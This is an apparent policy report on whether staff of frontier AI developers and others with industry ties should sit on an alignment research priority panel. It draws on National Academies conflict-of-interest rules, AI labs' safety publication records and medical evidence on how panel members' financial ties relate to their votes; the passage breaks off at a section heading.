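| Multi-agent safety | Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |

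The other 19 papers covered subjects outside the six agendas, mainly robustness, meaning how models behave when they receive unusual inputs. Safety by design is only a loose match for alignment theory, because it means building systems with formal guarantees, and theorists also do much other work. The count for multi-agent safety is zero because Delaney and colleagues found no DeepMind papers specifically about making interactions between AI agents safe, though DeepMind had published papers on how agents interact.

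Commercial incentives explain part of the pattern. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful, so companies had two reasons to invest in it. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Three areas had few or no papers, and they did not expect these incentives to grow much there: multi-agent safety, safety by design and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them. They thought these areas might progress slowly without public or charitable support.

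These figures are more than two years old and exclude unpublished work. Companies may withhold safety research because publishing it would help competitors or foreign governments, or because nobody has time to write it up. Casper and colleagues report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, so the zero for AI control is probably out of date.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* provides newer data, covering 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, with publications up to 2025. It used a Google language model to estimate from each title how likely the publication was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. This method can track how much safety work a company publishes, but it cannot separate interpretability from evaluations. It also relies on titles alone and compares DeepMind's papers with the other companies' blog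 posts. The 2024 review therefore remains the better guide to which agendas developers favour, provided that a panel treats it as a record of past research.

If the old pattern still roughly holds, a panel with many company researchers would know a lot about human feedback and interpretability but much less about multi-agent safety. It might then rate multi-agent safety research poorly even if no member wanted to help an employer.

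### What insiders know

A company's unpublished results could change a ranking, and a recent case gives some idea of how much stays private. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up too.

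That evidence matters to a priority panel because it bears on how much time alignment researchers have. Alignment theory may need a decade to produce usable results. A member who expects AI to transform the field within two years will probably favour evaluations and control, while one who expects slower progress has more reason to fund theory. Anthropic's staff and METR's evaluators can base their forecasts on material that a professor on the same panel has never seen.

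Published company documents are only a partial substitute. In a separate review in November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders must either trust METR's summary or go without the information. Anthropic may have a good reason for the redactions, since publishing how to speed up AI research could make the safety problem worse.

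Employees also gain practical knowledge that nobody writes down. They may know that a monitoring method produced so many false alarms that engineers switched it off, or that an interpretability tool worked on a small model but failed on a large one. Researchers seldom write papers about such failures.

METR's access shows that people can learn some of this without joining a developer's staff. But the company must consent to such access and can decide which findings the evaluators may repeat. An evaluator on the panel might therefore have seen the relevant evidence but be unable to describe it to the other members.

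### What employees can say

Employees face tighter limits, which a dispute at OpenAI has made more prominent. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

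The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company has legitimate reasons to protect sensitive information, including details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But the case could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer invited onto an alignment panel would want to know exactly what she may discuss, and might stay silent where the rules were vague. A wrong guess could get her fired, and employees who leave a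 company usually forfeit their unvested stock.

A week before the dismissals, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion within companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. People willing to challenge their managers may also be willing to contradict their employer on a panel. But they may not be willing to disclose their employer's unpublished results, which a panel needs more than their disagreement with company policy.

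A panel's organisers could deal with part of this problem before the first meeting by asking each employer to state in writing which subjects its employee may discuss and whether it expects to review the employee's comments. If a developer would let its researcher discuss only published work, the panel would lose much of the reason for inviting an insider, but the researcher would still have a financial conflict of interest from their salary and shares.

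## Would those ties disqualify someone under the National Academies' rules?

A current employee of a frontier developer would probably have a disqualifying conflict if the panel's ranking led to grants the company could win, but a professor with an unrestricted grant from the same company would not. For several other common ties, the answer depends on the task the sponsors set and how the academies interpret two words in their rules.

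A nominee has a financial conflict if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect a financial interest, but the National Academies' form does not define either word. The best clue is an example in the National Academies' 2025 policy for oversight boards, in which a board reviews the plan for a study of a federal programme and one member works for the contractor that runs the programme. The board's comments could change the study, and the study's findings could then cost the contractor money. The academies consider this a conflict, so an effect can count as direct and predictable even if it passes through an intermediate step. In this example, though, the affected company is known in advance.

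The test applies separately to a person's own assets and to their employer's finances. A £1 million grant would hardly move Anthropic's share price, but it would still be £1 million of income for Anthropic. An employee of a very large company could therefore have a conflict because of her job even if her shares did not create one.

### The case that a ranking is too remote

The National Academies' 2003 policy, since replaced, listed "defining research needs, priorities, opportunities and agendas" among the kinds of work that are often too broad to involve specific financial interests. A panel that ranks interpretability above multi-agent safety is doing this kind of work. It doesn't choose between companies, because the funders still have to accept the ranking, invite proposals and pick the winners, and nobody knows who will apply. Under the 2003 policy, an aerospace company's employee could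 serve on a broad study of new space missions, even though the company had a general business interest in them. The academies treated the employee's job as a possible source of bias to consider when choosing the other members.

The sums involved also support this argument. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at its offer price. If it won all of the illustrative panel's £27 million (roughly $36 million) and its market value rose by the same amount, the average employee's $43.9 million in options and stock units would gain about $1,100. Even this overstates the gain, because the company would have to spend the grant on research.

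The best argument for treating these interests as remote is that a strict reading would disqualify almost everyone. The form covers employment by any organisation with a financial interest, and a university also gains when its professors' field receives more grants. If a general ranking were treated as affecting employers directly, the academies would have to exclude machine-learning professors along with the companies' engineers. They evidently did not intend this in 2003, when their policy allowed a faculty member to help set funding priorities for a field in which the member's university did research.

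### The case that it is not

The argument for remoteness is weaker when the sponsors already have the money and want advice on spending it. Suppose companies may apply, and the panel's top priority is research that requires access to the inner workings of the largest models. Only a few developers could do much of that work, so it would be easy to predict who would benefit. This is close to the contractor example. An employee could not rely on the gain being small either, because the form sets no minimum for the effect on an employer. Its $15,000 floor applies only to the value of a nominee's assets.

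A panel's ranking could also endorse something a company sells. Ranking evaluations first would help every testing firm a little, but that benefit is probably too general to count as a conflict. Advising funders to pay for testing on one company's platform, however, would promote a product. The 2003 policy called for careful consideration of conflicts when a committee evaluated "a specific proprietary technology".

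Safeguards might involve the largest sums. Suppose the panel ranks AI control first, the research succeeds, and regulators then require developers to have a second model check every action an AI agent takes. This could cost developers far more than any grant, so an employee might have a reason to rank control low. But the academies would probably not consider the financial effect direct, because it would depend on the research working and a regulator acting on it. The effect would be direct enough if the panel itself recommended that the government require such checks.

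POGO objects that "quibbling" over directness could let the academies excuse a wide range of conflicts. It prefers the approach of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which has asked authors to disclose ties to any party whose interests "may be affected" by their article. That standard works well for disclosure, but using it to exclude people would again disqualify the professors.

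The argument for remoteness is therefore convincing when the ranking is purely scientific, but not when sponsors will use it to award money that companies can win.

### How the task changes the answer

Suppose the sponsors ask which of the six agendas would most reduce the risk from AI over the next ten years, but attach no budget and promise no particular action. An interpretability engineer at a developer could answer without affecting any identifiable payment to her employer. If the sponsors instead ask how to divide £27 million among the agendas in a funding call open to companies, her answer could affect whether her employer receives a grant.

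Barring companies from the call would remove most of that problem. The developer might still save money if public funds paid for research it would otherwise have done, but that effect is much harder to predict. A sponsor that wants developers' staff on its panel could therefore make them easier to appoint by making their employers ineligible for funding. This would not help the professors, whose universities could still apply.

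However, the academies should judge a task by its likely use, even if its sponsors give it a vague title. For example, sponsors might call a task a "scientific assessment" when they have already agreed to fund whatever it ranks first.

### Company employees on the academies' AI committees

The academies have treated company employees on their AI committees inconsistently. The committee closest in subject to an alignment panel wrote the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda for using machine learning safely in systems that could injure people. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, paid for it. According to the National Academies' biographies, the members included Ashley Llorens, a vice president at Microsoft Research, and Robert Griffin, IBM's director of product safety and hardware compliance. The membership list includes no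 conflict-of-interest note for either. The academies apparently thought that a general research agenda would not affect Microsoft's or IBM's finances directly enough to create a conflict.

The committee behind the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) included three company employees: Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz; the chief economist of the payroll company ADP; and the head of AI research at JPMorgan Chase. A note under the list of members refers to a single unavoidable conflict, so at least two of the three seem to have served without one.

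The National Academies were stricter about the panel for *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), which recommended investments in AI to the US Department of Energy. They found that Petros Koumoutsakos had a conflict of interest because he was on sabbatical at Google DeepMind. They also found that Michael Kearns, a professor who worked with Amazon as an Amazon Scholar, had a conflict. They were probably stricter because the department might buy models or computing from such companies.

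That explanation does not fit the National Academies' *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023), a broad framework for developing new medical technology. The academies found that Jianying Hu, who led IBM's research on AI for healthcare, had a conflict of interest, citing only her positions at IBM. They found that Amy Abernethy, an executive at Alphabet's health company Verily who also held shares in several biotechnology firms, had one too. Hu's research was closer to her committee's subject than Griffin's compliance work was to his, but the test concerns the employer's finances, and both worked for IBM.

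Two of Anthropic's co-founders have contributed to National Academies studies without being committee members. The Academies list Jared Kaplan among the people who briefed the machine-learning safety committee. Jack Clark briefed the Future of Work committee in July 2022 and later reviewed its draft.

### Seven nominees

The table applies the test to seven people whom the organisers of an alignment panel might want. It covers financial conflicts and the separate rule on sponsors' employees. "Open" means the academies could reasonably decide either way.

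| Nominee | Ranking with no budget attached | Ranking for a £27 million call open to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee with shares | Open | Conflict |
| Former employee with vested shares | Probably no conflict | Open, but a conflict is likely |
| Professor with a developer's unrestricted merit grant | No conflict | No conflict from the grant |
| Professor whose funder reviews her publications | Probably no conflict | Conflict if the company can block or delay them; otherwise open |
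| Non-profit evaluator under contract to a developer | Probably no conflict | Conflict if her employer would apply |
| Government researcher | Barred if the employer is a sponsor, with exceptions | Same |
| Researcher married to a developer's employee | Probably no conflict | Open, but a conflict is likely if the spouse has shares |

For the developer's employee, the job matters more than the shares. If her company can compete for the £27 million, the panel's work could directly affect its income, so she would still have a conflict even if she sold all her shares. When no budget is attached, the precedents differ. The aerospace employee could have served under the 2003 policy, and Llorens and Griffin did serve on a comparable committee, but Hu needed an exception. A cautious organiser would assume that the employee has a conflict and consider making an exception for her too.

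For a former employee, only the shares are a concern, since the academies publish past jobs but don't exclude people for them. The shares may count as a conflict even though the ranking seems unlikely to change their price predictably. In their 2025 climate study, the academies published conflicts for two members with shares in energy and engine companies, although a single report would hardly move the share price of a large company in either industry.

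In an older case, the National Academies found that Reed Tuckson had a conflict because he was a former executive vice president of the insurer UnitedHealth Group (*Making Medicines Affordable*, 2018). This is odd because their policy at the time excluded expired interests. He may have had a current interest that the report's statement on the conflict omitted. Someone who has left a developer but still holds millions of dollars in its shares should expect questions, and a lock-up may prevent her from selling in time.

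The professor with an unrestricted merit grant can serve under either task, but the form does not specify who must judge the merit, and POGO objects to relying on the company's word. The exemption covers only research support, not fees for advice. She would be wise to list a large grant under the form's general question about anything that could affect public perception of the committee's objectivity.

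Company review of publications is harder to judge because contracts differ. If the company can veto a paper or delay it for six months, it restricts publication and the exemption does not apply. The professor then has a conflict if the ranking could directly affect that company. If the company has two weeks to send comments that she may ignore, its role seems too limited to count as a restriction. A right to remove confidential information falls between these cases, since it might cover a password or an embarrassing result. The academies' staff would need to read the contract.

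The non-profit evaluator might have a conflict through her employer. If evaluations came first and the funders invited bids for testing, her organisation could win some of the work. Its non-profit status would not protect her. In *Options for a National Plan for Smart Manufacturing* (2024), the National Academies found that James Davis had a conflict. He was the principal investigator of a research institute that brings together companies, universities and non-profits and is sponsored by the Department of Energy.

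Her organisation also has a contract with the developer. If she personally advises the company for a fee, she has a current tie to it. If the company pays only the organisation, the form is as unclear as it is about a company's payment to a university. POGO gives the example of a committee member who works for the American Cancer Society, which receives millions of dollars from drug companies.

A government researcher usually has no shares or company salary to declare, but her employer may be paying for the panel. If the UK AI Security Institute sponsored the panel, the rule against sponsors' employees would exclude most of the government candidates, apart from any who qualified for the 2003 exception. According to the academies' policy for oversight boards, other members may also defer to someone whose agency provides the money. This risk grows with the person's seniority.

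The last nominee's eligibility depends on how the developer pays her husband, because his shares, not his job, can disqualify her. Anthropic employees usually hold shares, so if he worked there she would be in much the same position as the former employee. If a developer paid him only in cash, she could serve under either task. The form does not make clear whether unvested stock units count as financial instruments.

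### Could the academies call a developer's conflict unavoidable?

A nominee with a conflict can still serve if the academies find it unavoidable. *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need*, the 2025 report with three such members, is a useful precedent because its committee also advised on research priorities. It studied how to bring investment in new treatments closer to patients' unmet needs. The National Academies gave a different reason for keeping each member:

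- Scott Howell consulted for companies such as Jazz Pharmaceuticals and owned shares in Novartis and UnitedHealth. The academies said the committee needed someone with current experience of how large drug companies make strategic investments, and cited his work on getting medicines to patients.
- Edith Perez was chief medical officer of Bolt Biotherapeutics and a director of another drug developer, and her spouse had shares in Genentech. The academies wanted current experience of every phase of drug development.
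- David Scheer advised two biotechnology companies and sat on the boards of others. The academies wanted someone who understood how investors finance, commercialise and sell new treatments.

The case for Perez is the most convincing, since few people have taken a drug from basic research to launch. But she moved from chief medical officer to adviser at Bolt in July 2024, and the academies recorded the change without saying whether it affected their reasoning. Scheer's expertise seems easier to find elsewhere. A retired investor might know how companies finance and sell treatments, and the academies did not say his experience had to be current.

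These findings depend largely on the requirement that experience be current. In the smart manufacturing study, the academies required someone with current experience of leading a small business that develops smart manufacturing tools. Stuart Lawrence was chief executive of such a business, Titan Robotics. Anyone else who met that requirement would also have been running a company in the industry, so almost every candidate would have had a conflict, and the academies were almost certain to find that they could not avoid one.

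The organisers of an alignment panel could avoid this circularity by asking whether the panel would rank an agenda worse without an insider's experience. It probably would not for alignment theory and multi-agent safety. In the 2024 review, developers had published little on either, and many of the relevant specialists are at universities. An exception for evaluations would also be hard to defend, because METR's staff have studied Anthropic's internal data without working for the company. The answer is less clear for AI control, since much of the relevant experience may come from monitoring agents inside developers.

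The argument for an exception is stronger for scalable oversight and interpretability on the largest models, where insiders may know of failures that outsiders cannot study. Even there, the academies usually ask for "at least one" person with the required experience. That might justify a seat or two for developers' staff, but not all of the three to seven employees that a random draw from the field could produce, unless each filled a different gap.

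For the foundation models report, the National Academies wanted "one or more members" with direct current experience of leading companies' models. Kearns had that experience and also directed a university research centre. An alignment panel could look for people who also combine company work with a university post before turning to full-time company employees. People with such joint roles would still need an exception, but they might have much less money at stake.

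The briefings by Kaplan and Clark complicate the case for any exception, because a panel may not need an insider as a member if that person can explain the evidence at a meeting. The best reply is that members often discover what they need to know only when they compare agendas in private, after the speaker has left. Organisers who rely on briefings should also heed POGO's complaint about a 2021 study of wasted cancer drugs. The study's report cited a Harvard professor's presentation at length without mentioning that drug companies partly funded the programme he led.

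### What the rules miss

A researcher can be attached to an agenda without a financial stake in it. Under the 2003 policy, a member could help assess a field that included his own papers, but could not serve on a committee whose central purpose was to evaluate his work or his employer's. This distinction is easy to apply to interpretability, where hundreds of people publish. It is harder to apply to approaches in alignment theory that come from a handful of people, because ranking one such approach is close to judging a single laboratory. The current form has no question about attachment to an agenda, although it would reveal the researcher's published opinions. The Animal Welfare Institute complained about this kind of attachment on the primate committee, most of whose members had used animals in their research.

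Hopes of a future job are even harder to detect. In the drug-waste study, POGO found that at least seven of the 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One of them was an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour while he served. *National Academy of Sciences scandal and the concept of countervailing power* (2021) reports that the academies defended two members, whose board seats or consulting work had gone undisclosed, by saying that neither had a current conflict at the time of the study. By that standard, a professor could help rank a developer's preferred agenda first and join the developer a month after publication without breaking any rule, provided she had not applied or begun negotiating before the panel finished.

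Dependence on model access may already fall under the rules, but the form does not make this clear. The 2003 policy listed "substantial non-financial research support" among the interests the academies would examine when a committee reviewed a sponsor's programme. The current form refers only to "research support". If early access to an unreleased model counts as research support, a confidentiality agreement that limits what the professor may publish could remove the exemption for merit-based support. She would then have a conflict if the ranking could directly affect the developer, even though she had never received money from it. If access does not count, she might not have to mention it. An organiser who adapts the form for an alignment panel should ask about access explicitly, including whether the company can withdraw it and what the researcher has agreed not to publish.

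## Do members' industry ties change what expert panels conclude?

On average, panel members with industry ties seem to vote slightly more favourably, and those with close ties to a single company may vote much more favourably. Almost all the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare how people with and without ties voted on the same drug. The evidence on whether the ties cause the difference is much weaker.

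### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug before it makes a decision. An official reads out the members' financial interests at the start of the meeting, and the FDA publishes transcripts. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004, of which 76 included a yes-or-no vote they could analyse. They compared members within each meeting, who had all heard the same evidence. Members with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor were 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than members without one (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 17 per cent). That estimate uses only 23 meetings, because the others had a unanimous vote or no member with a tie.

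Members with ties to a competitor were 20 per cent more likely to vote for the drug, even though its approval would presumably hurt the competitor. Members with ties to the drug's own maker were not clearly more or less likely to vote for it, but the data came from 11 meetings, too few to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had ties, and no result changed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the agency's supporters took this as proof that its conflict rules were working, even though leading critics of the FDA had done the study. The recount made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at only eight. These counts are weaker evidence that ties swayed votes than they appear, because the recount included unanimous votes, and removing any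 member from a unanimous vote in favour shrinks the margin, whether or not that member has ties.

When a vote is close, the result can depend on whether members with industry ties are included. In 2005 an FDA committee considered three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Lurie and colleagues report that 93 per cent of the votes from members who had received consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56 per cent of the votes from members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

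In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. Members tied only to the maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug compared with members without ties. If half of the members without ties voted for a drug, about 60 per cent of those tied only to its maker would do so. For members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would mean about 83 per cent support on the same assumption. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which Pham-Kanter could not distinguish from no effect.

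The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) also found that members who owned shares only in the maker, or gave paid talks only for it, tended to vote more favourably. Those who received honoraria from both the maker and its competitors tended to vote less favourably.

Other researchers have found less evidence of bias towards industry. The FDA commissioned the consultancy ERG to study votes from 2001 to 2008. According to The Milbank Quarterly, ERG found no statistically significant relationship between conflicts of interest and votes. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for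 approval. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), from the US government's audit office, reports that the FDA has not finalised its guidance on how to determine whether a financial conflict exists.

### Guidelines and other medical advice

People who write editorials or clinical guidelines, which recommend treatments to doctors, have more freedom than people voting on a single drug. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of such advice and pooled the data where possible. In the table, a relative risk above 1 means that documents or votes with financial conflicts favoured the drug or device more often than those without.

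| Type of advice | Sample | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types combined | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |
| Individual committee members' votes | 17,816 votes | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.21 |

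The estimates for all four types of document point in the same direction, but each interval includes 1, the value for no difference. The combined estimate is more precise, though the team added it after planning the main analysis. The quality of the studies is a bigger problem. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged 20 of the 21 to have inadequate methods overall, and 15 did not properly account for other differences between the documents, such as the drugs or patients they covered. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* concludes from the same figures that the influence of conflicts on guideline recommendations "remains uncertain".

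Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a plain-language account of the review, still advises readers to rely mainly on guidelines, opinion pieces and narrative reviews by authors without financial conflicts. That is sensible when a reader can choose between two equally good guidelines, but a funder with only one alignment panel does not have that choice.

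Opinion pieces had by far the largest estimate, but it is very imprecise. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that authors with conflicts may be more inclined to confirm what they already believe, and that an editorial gives them more room to do so than a guideline with standardised methods. If they are right, a panel that discusses agendas without agreed criteria would be more prone to this bias than one that scores each agenda for importance and tractability.

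Documents with a conflicted majority of authors had much the same results as those with a conflicted minority, but the data were too sparse to show whether the proportion matters. None of the studies recorded whether a conflicted author chaired the group.

A study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening may be the most relevant result for alignment, because it is the closest medical parallel to an interpretability researcher ranking interpretability. Guidelines with a radiologist among their authors were about twice as likely as the others to recommend routine screening. The confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so chance could explain the difference. Even here, money and professional outlook overlap, since radiologists earn part of their income from screening.

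*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a more recent review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts were linked to their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of speaking in the drug's favour.

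Most speakers supported the drugs anyway, so a modest difference in support produces large odds ratios like those. Raising support from 85 to 94 per cent, for example, nearly triples the odds. In a study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, speakers with a conflict were 11 per cent more likely to support the drug than those who reported none.

### Does the money change the vote?

Companies choose their advisers, and a drug company will naturally invite doctors who already think well of its product. Those doctors might vote for it even if the fee had no effect on them. Kyle and Camara's *Experts and Financial Ties* points out that industry ties may also go with relevant expertise, so a member with ties may see merits that colleagues have missed. Among the speakers in the Mass General Brigham study, 99 per cent of patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug supported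 it. Many had that experience through clinical trials. If a company paid such a patient's fare to the meeting, the fare probably had little effect on the testimony.

Lurie and colleagues' result on competitors fits this explanation. They suggest that a tie to any drug company might signal a favourable attitude to the industry. Pham-Kanter's results fit it less well, because members with ties to several companies should then also have been clearly more favourable. However, her odds ratios for the two groups, 1.49 and 1.16, are not far apart, and a company could still recruit people who admire its drug in particular.

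These studies may also underestimate the effect of money. During the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in a company that the meeting was likely to affect. If larger sums have more influence, this rule kept the people most likely to be influenced from voting.

Congress then passed an act that in effect excluded members with conflicts, creating something close to an experiment. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval went up. If the excluded members' ties had been the main reason for favourable votes, those votes should have fallen. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the drugs before the committees may also have changed, but it does show that a rule against conflicts can reduce a panel's expertise without making it tougher on industry.

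A better study would follow the same experts' votes before and after they began taking a company's money. This would help show whether the money changed their opinions or they already held them, which affects how an alignment panel should handle the conflict. Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic because she already believed in interpretability. Selling her shares would remove a financial interest but wouldn't change her opinion, so the panel would still need someone who disagreed with her. If owning the shares had changed her opinion, selling them before she joined the panel might help, though perhaps not immediately.

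### The National Academies' record

Critics of the National Academies have several times counted the industry ties of committee members. These counts are good evidence that ties were common and often undisclosed, but not that the ties changed the committees' reports.

The broadest count came from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health advocacy group. In *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies*, Goozner and Maudlin (2006) checked the backgrounds of 320 people on 21 committees. At least 56, or nearly one in five, had had financial ties within the past five years to a company or industry relevant to their committee's topic. The academies had disclosed such ties on their website in only 46 per cent of cases. At least 66 members had a record of pro-industry positions, while nine had worked for, or were closely identified with, environmental or public interest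 groups. The centre did not assess the quality of any report, and its director wrote that nobody could know whether avoiding conflicts would have improved the recommendations.

The academies' own figures are far lower. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that they used about 5,500 experts in 2016 and found a relevant conflict in 14, or about one in 400. The years and committees differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how each group defined a conflict. The academies counted only current interests, while the centre went back five years. An alignment panel could therefore have no conflicts under the academies' definition and many under the centre's.

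The same disagreement arose over genetically engineered crops. In 2016 an academies committee found no evidence that foods from these crops were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Sheldon Krimsky, a professor at Tufts University, and Tim Schwab, of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch, then reported that six of its 20 members had financial conflicts not disclosed in the report. All six were university researchers whose ties came from research grants or potentially patentable discoveries. Krimsky and Schwab found no member with significant links to groups sceptical of the crops. They also noted that the seed companies Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each given the academies between $1 million and $5 million.

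The academies replied that every member had complied with their policy and that it was "unfair and disingenuous" to judge the committee by someone else's definition. A month later they announced a review of that policy. Both positions are defensible, because the members had followed the rules but readers of the report lacked information that many would have wanted.

The committee on discarded drugs is a rare case where a panel's advice can be compared with an outside estimate. Congress had asked whether drug companies should refund the cost of medicine left over in oversized vials. In 2021 the committee advised against trying to recover the money, partly because companies could raise their prices in response. POGO's *At Least Half of Panel Advising Congress on Drug Policy Had Undisclosed* (2021) found that seven of the 14 members had undisclosed ties and two more had conflicts that the academies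 had declared unavoidable, so nine had past or present ties to drug companies.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, calculated that one version of the refund would save the government $3.2 billion, which implies that higher prices would not cancel out the savings. The Senate soon passed a bill with a refund requirement. One committee member, Anupam Jena, had predicted in a webinar that if the government paid for only half a vial, companies would "just double the price". As an expert witness for Merck, he had argued that sales of its cholesterol drug were sensitive to price. Both views could be right, since a cancer patient may have fewer alternatives than someone with high cholesterol. But a reader who knew about his work for Merck could have asked him to explain the difference.

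The academies said the committee had an appropriate balance of expertise and perspectives. They had identified no other current conflicts when they formed it, no corporate grants had paid for the study, and outside reviewers had checked the report. Jena said he had disclosed all his financial relationships to the academies and that none of his consulting concerned drug waste. Another member, Tina Shih, said she had last done paid work for a drug company ten days before the academies approached her. She agreed that a continuing relationship should have disqualified her.

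POGO disclosed a relevant tie of its own. Arnold Ventures, a funder that supports making prescription drugs more affordable, had given it $800,000 for unrelated work on pandemic spending. The critics in these disputes mostly work for organisations that campaign on such issues, and they chose which committees to investigate. Readers can check their evidence about individual members, but the same proportions may not hold across all the academies' committees.

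### What disclosure achieves

The FDA's experience suggests that disclosure improves the public record more than it changes panels. In January 2002 the agency began requiring members at meetings on specific products to disclose the type and value of their ties and whether these involved the maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that members disclosed these details in at least 94 per cent of cases afterwards, but the proportion of members who had conflicts or stepped aside barely changed. The new rule did not require members to name the competitor, and the share of disclosures that named one fell from 54 to 1 per cent.

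Laboratory experiments raise the possibility that disclosing a conflict of interest makes advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers' estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high. Advisers with an incentive to exaggerate did so more when they had to disclose it. The volunteers discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

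The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to push harder, or expected their listeners to discount the advice. An alignment panel differs from this game because its members can challenge one another and have reputations to protect in a small field. But a member who has announced her employer at the first meeting could still feel free to argue for the agenda that employer favours.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict, yet could feel more obliged to follow the advice, because refusing might seem to deny the adviser a benefit or signal distrust. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private. A panel could easily create both conditions by having staff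 circulate members' interests in writing and by using a secret ballot for ratings.

Sah and Loewenstein found a more encouraging effect in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, knowing they would have to disclose it led more of them to avoid it. A disclosure rule might deter a professor from taking a consulting fee before joining a panel, but it might have much less effect on a developer's employee, who would have to leave her job to avoid the conflict.

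Publishing members' interests and votes also lets researchers study how the two are related, a benefit that experiments of this kind don't measure. Pham-Kanter could compare thousands of votes only because records of both existed. If alignment panels published theirs, researchers could eventually do the same for them. Panels that want a secret ballot could publish average ratings for members with and without ties, provided the groups were large enough to hide individuals.

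### Industry influence on AI research

Existing studies of AI examine researchers' publications rather than their votes. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used the text of research papers to compare the range of topics studied in universities and companies. Research involving companies covered a narrower range and had more influence on later work. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, the data-intensive method behind today's chatbots, and did less work on other methods and on the social and ethical implications of AI.

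This matches the concentration in developers' safety papers, but it does not show that working for a company narrows anyone's judgment. Researchers who want to study deep learning have a good reason to work at companies, because companies own the computers it needs. The drug studies have the same selection problem, but they at least compare people who were answering the same question.

No published study appears to compare the votes or ratings of AI panel members with and without ties to developers. Existing surveys are of little help, since the one by O'Brien and colleagues had too few raters per topic to split by employer. A larger survey could ask each expert about salary, shares, grants and model access, then compare their ratings of the same agendas. Panel organisers could then see how much the choice of members matters, though not whether the ties had shaped people's views.

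### How far the medical evidence carries over

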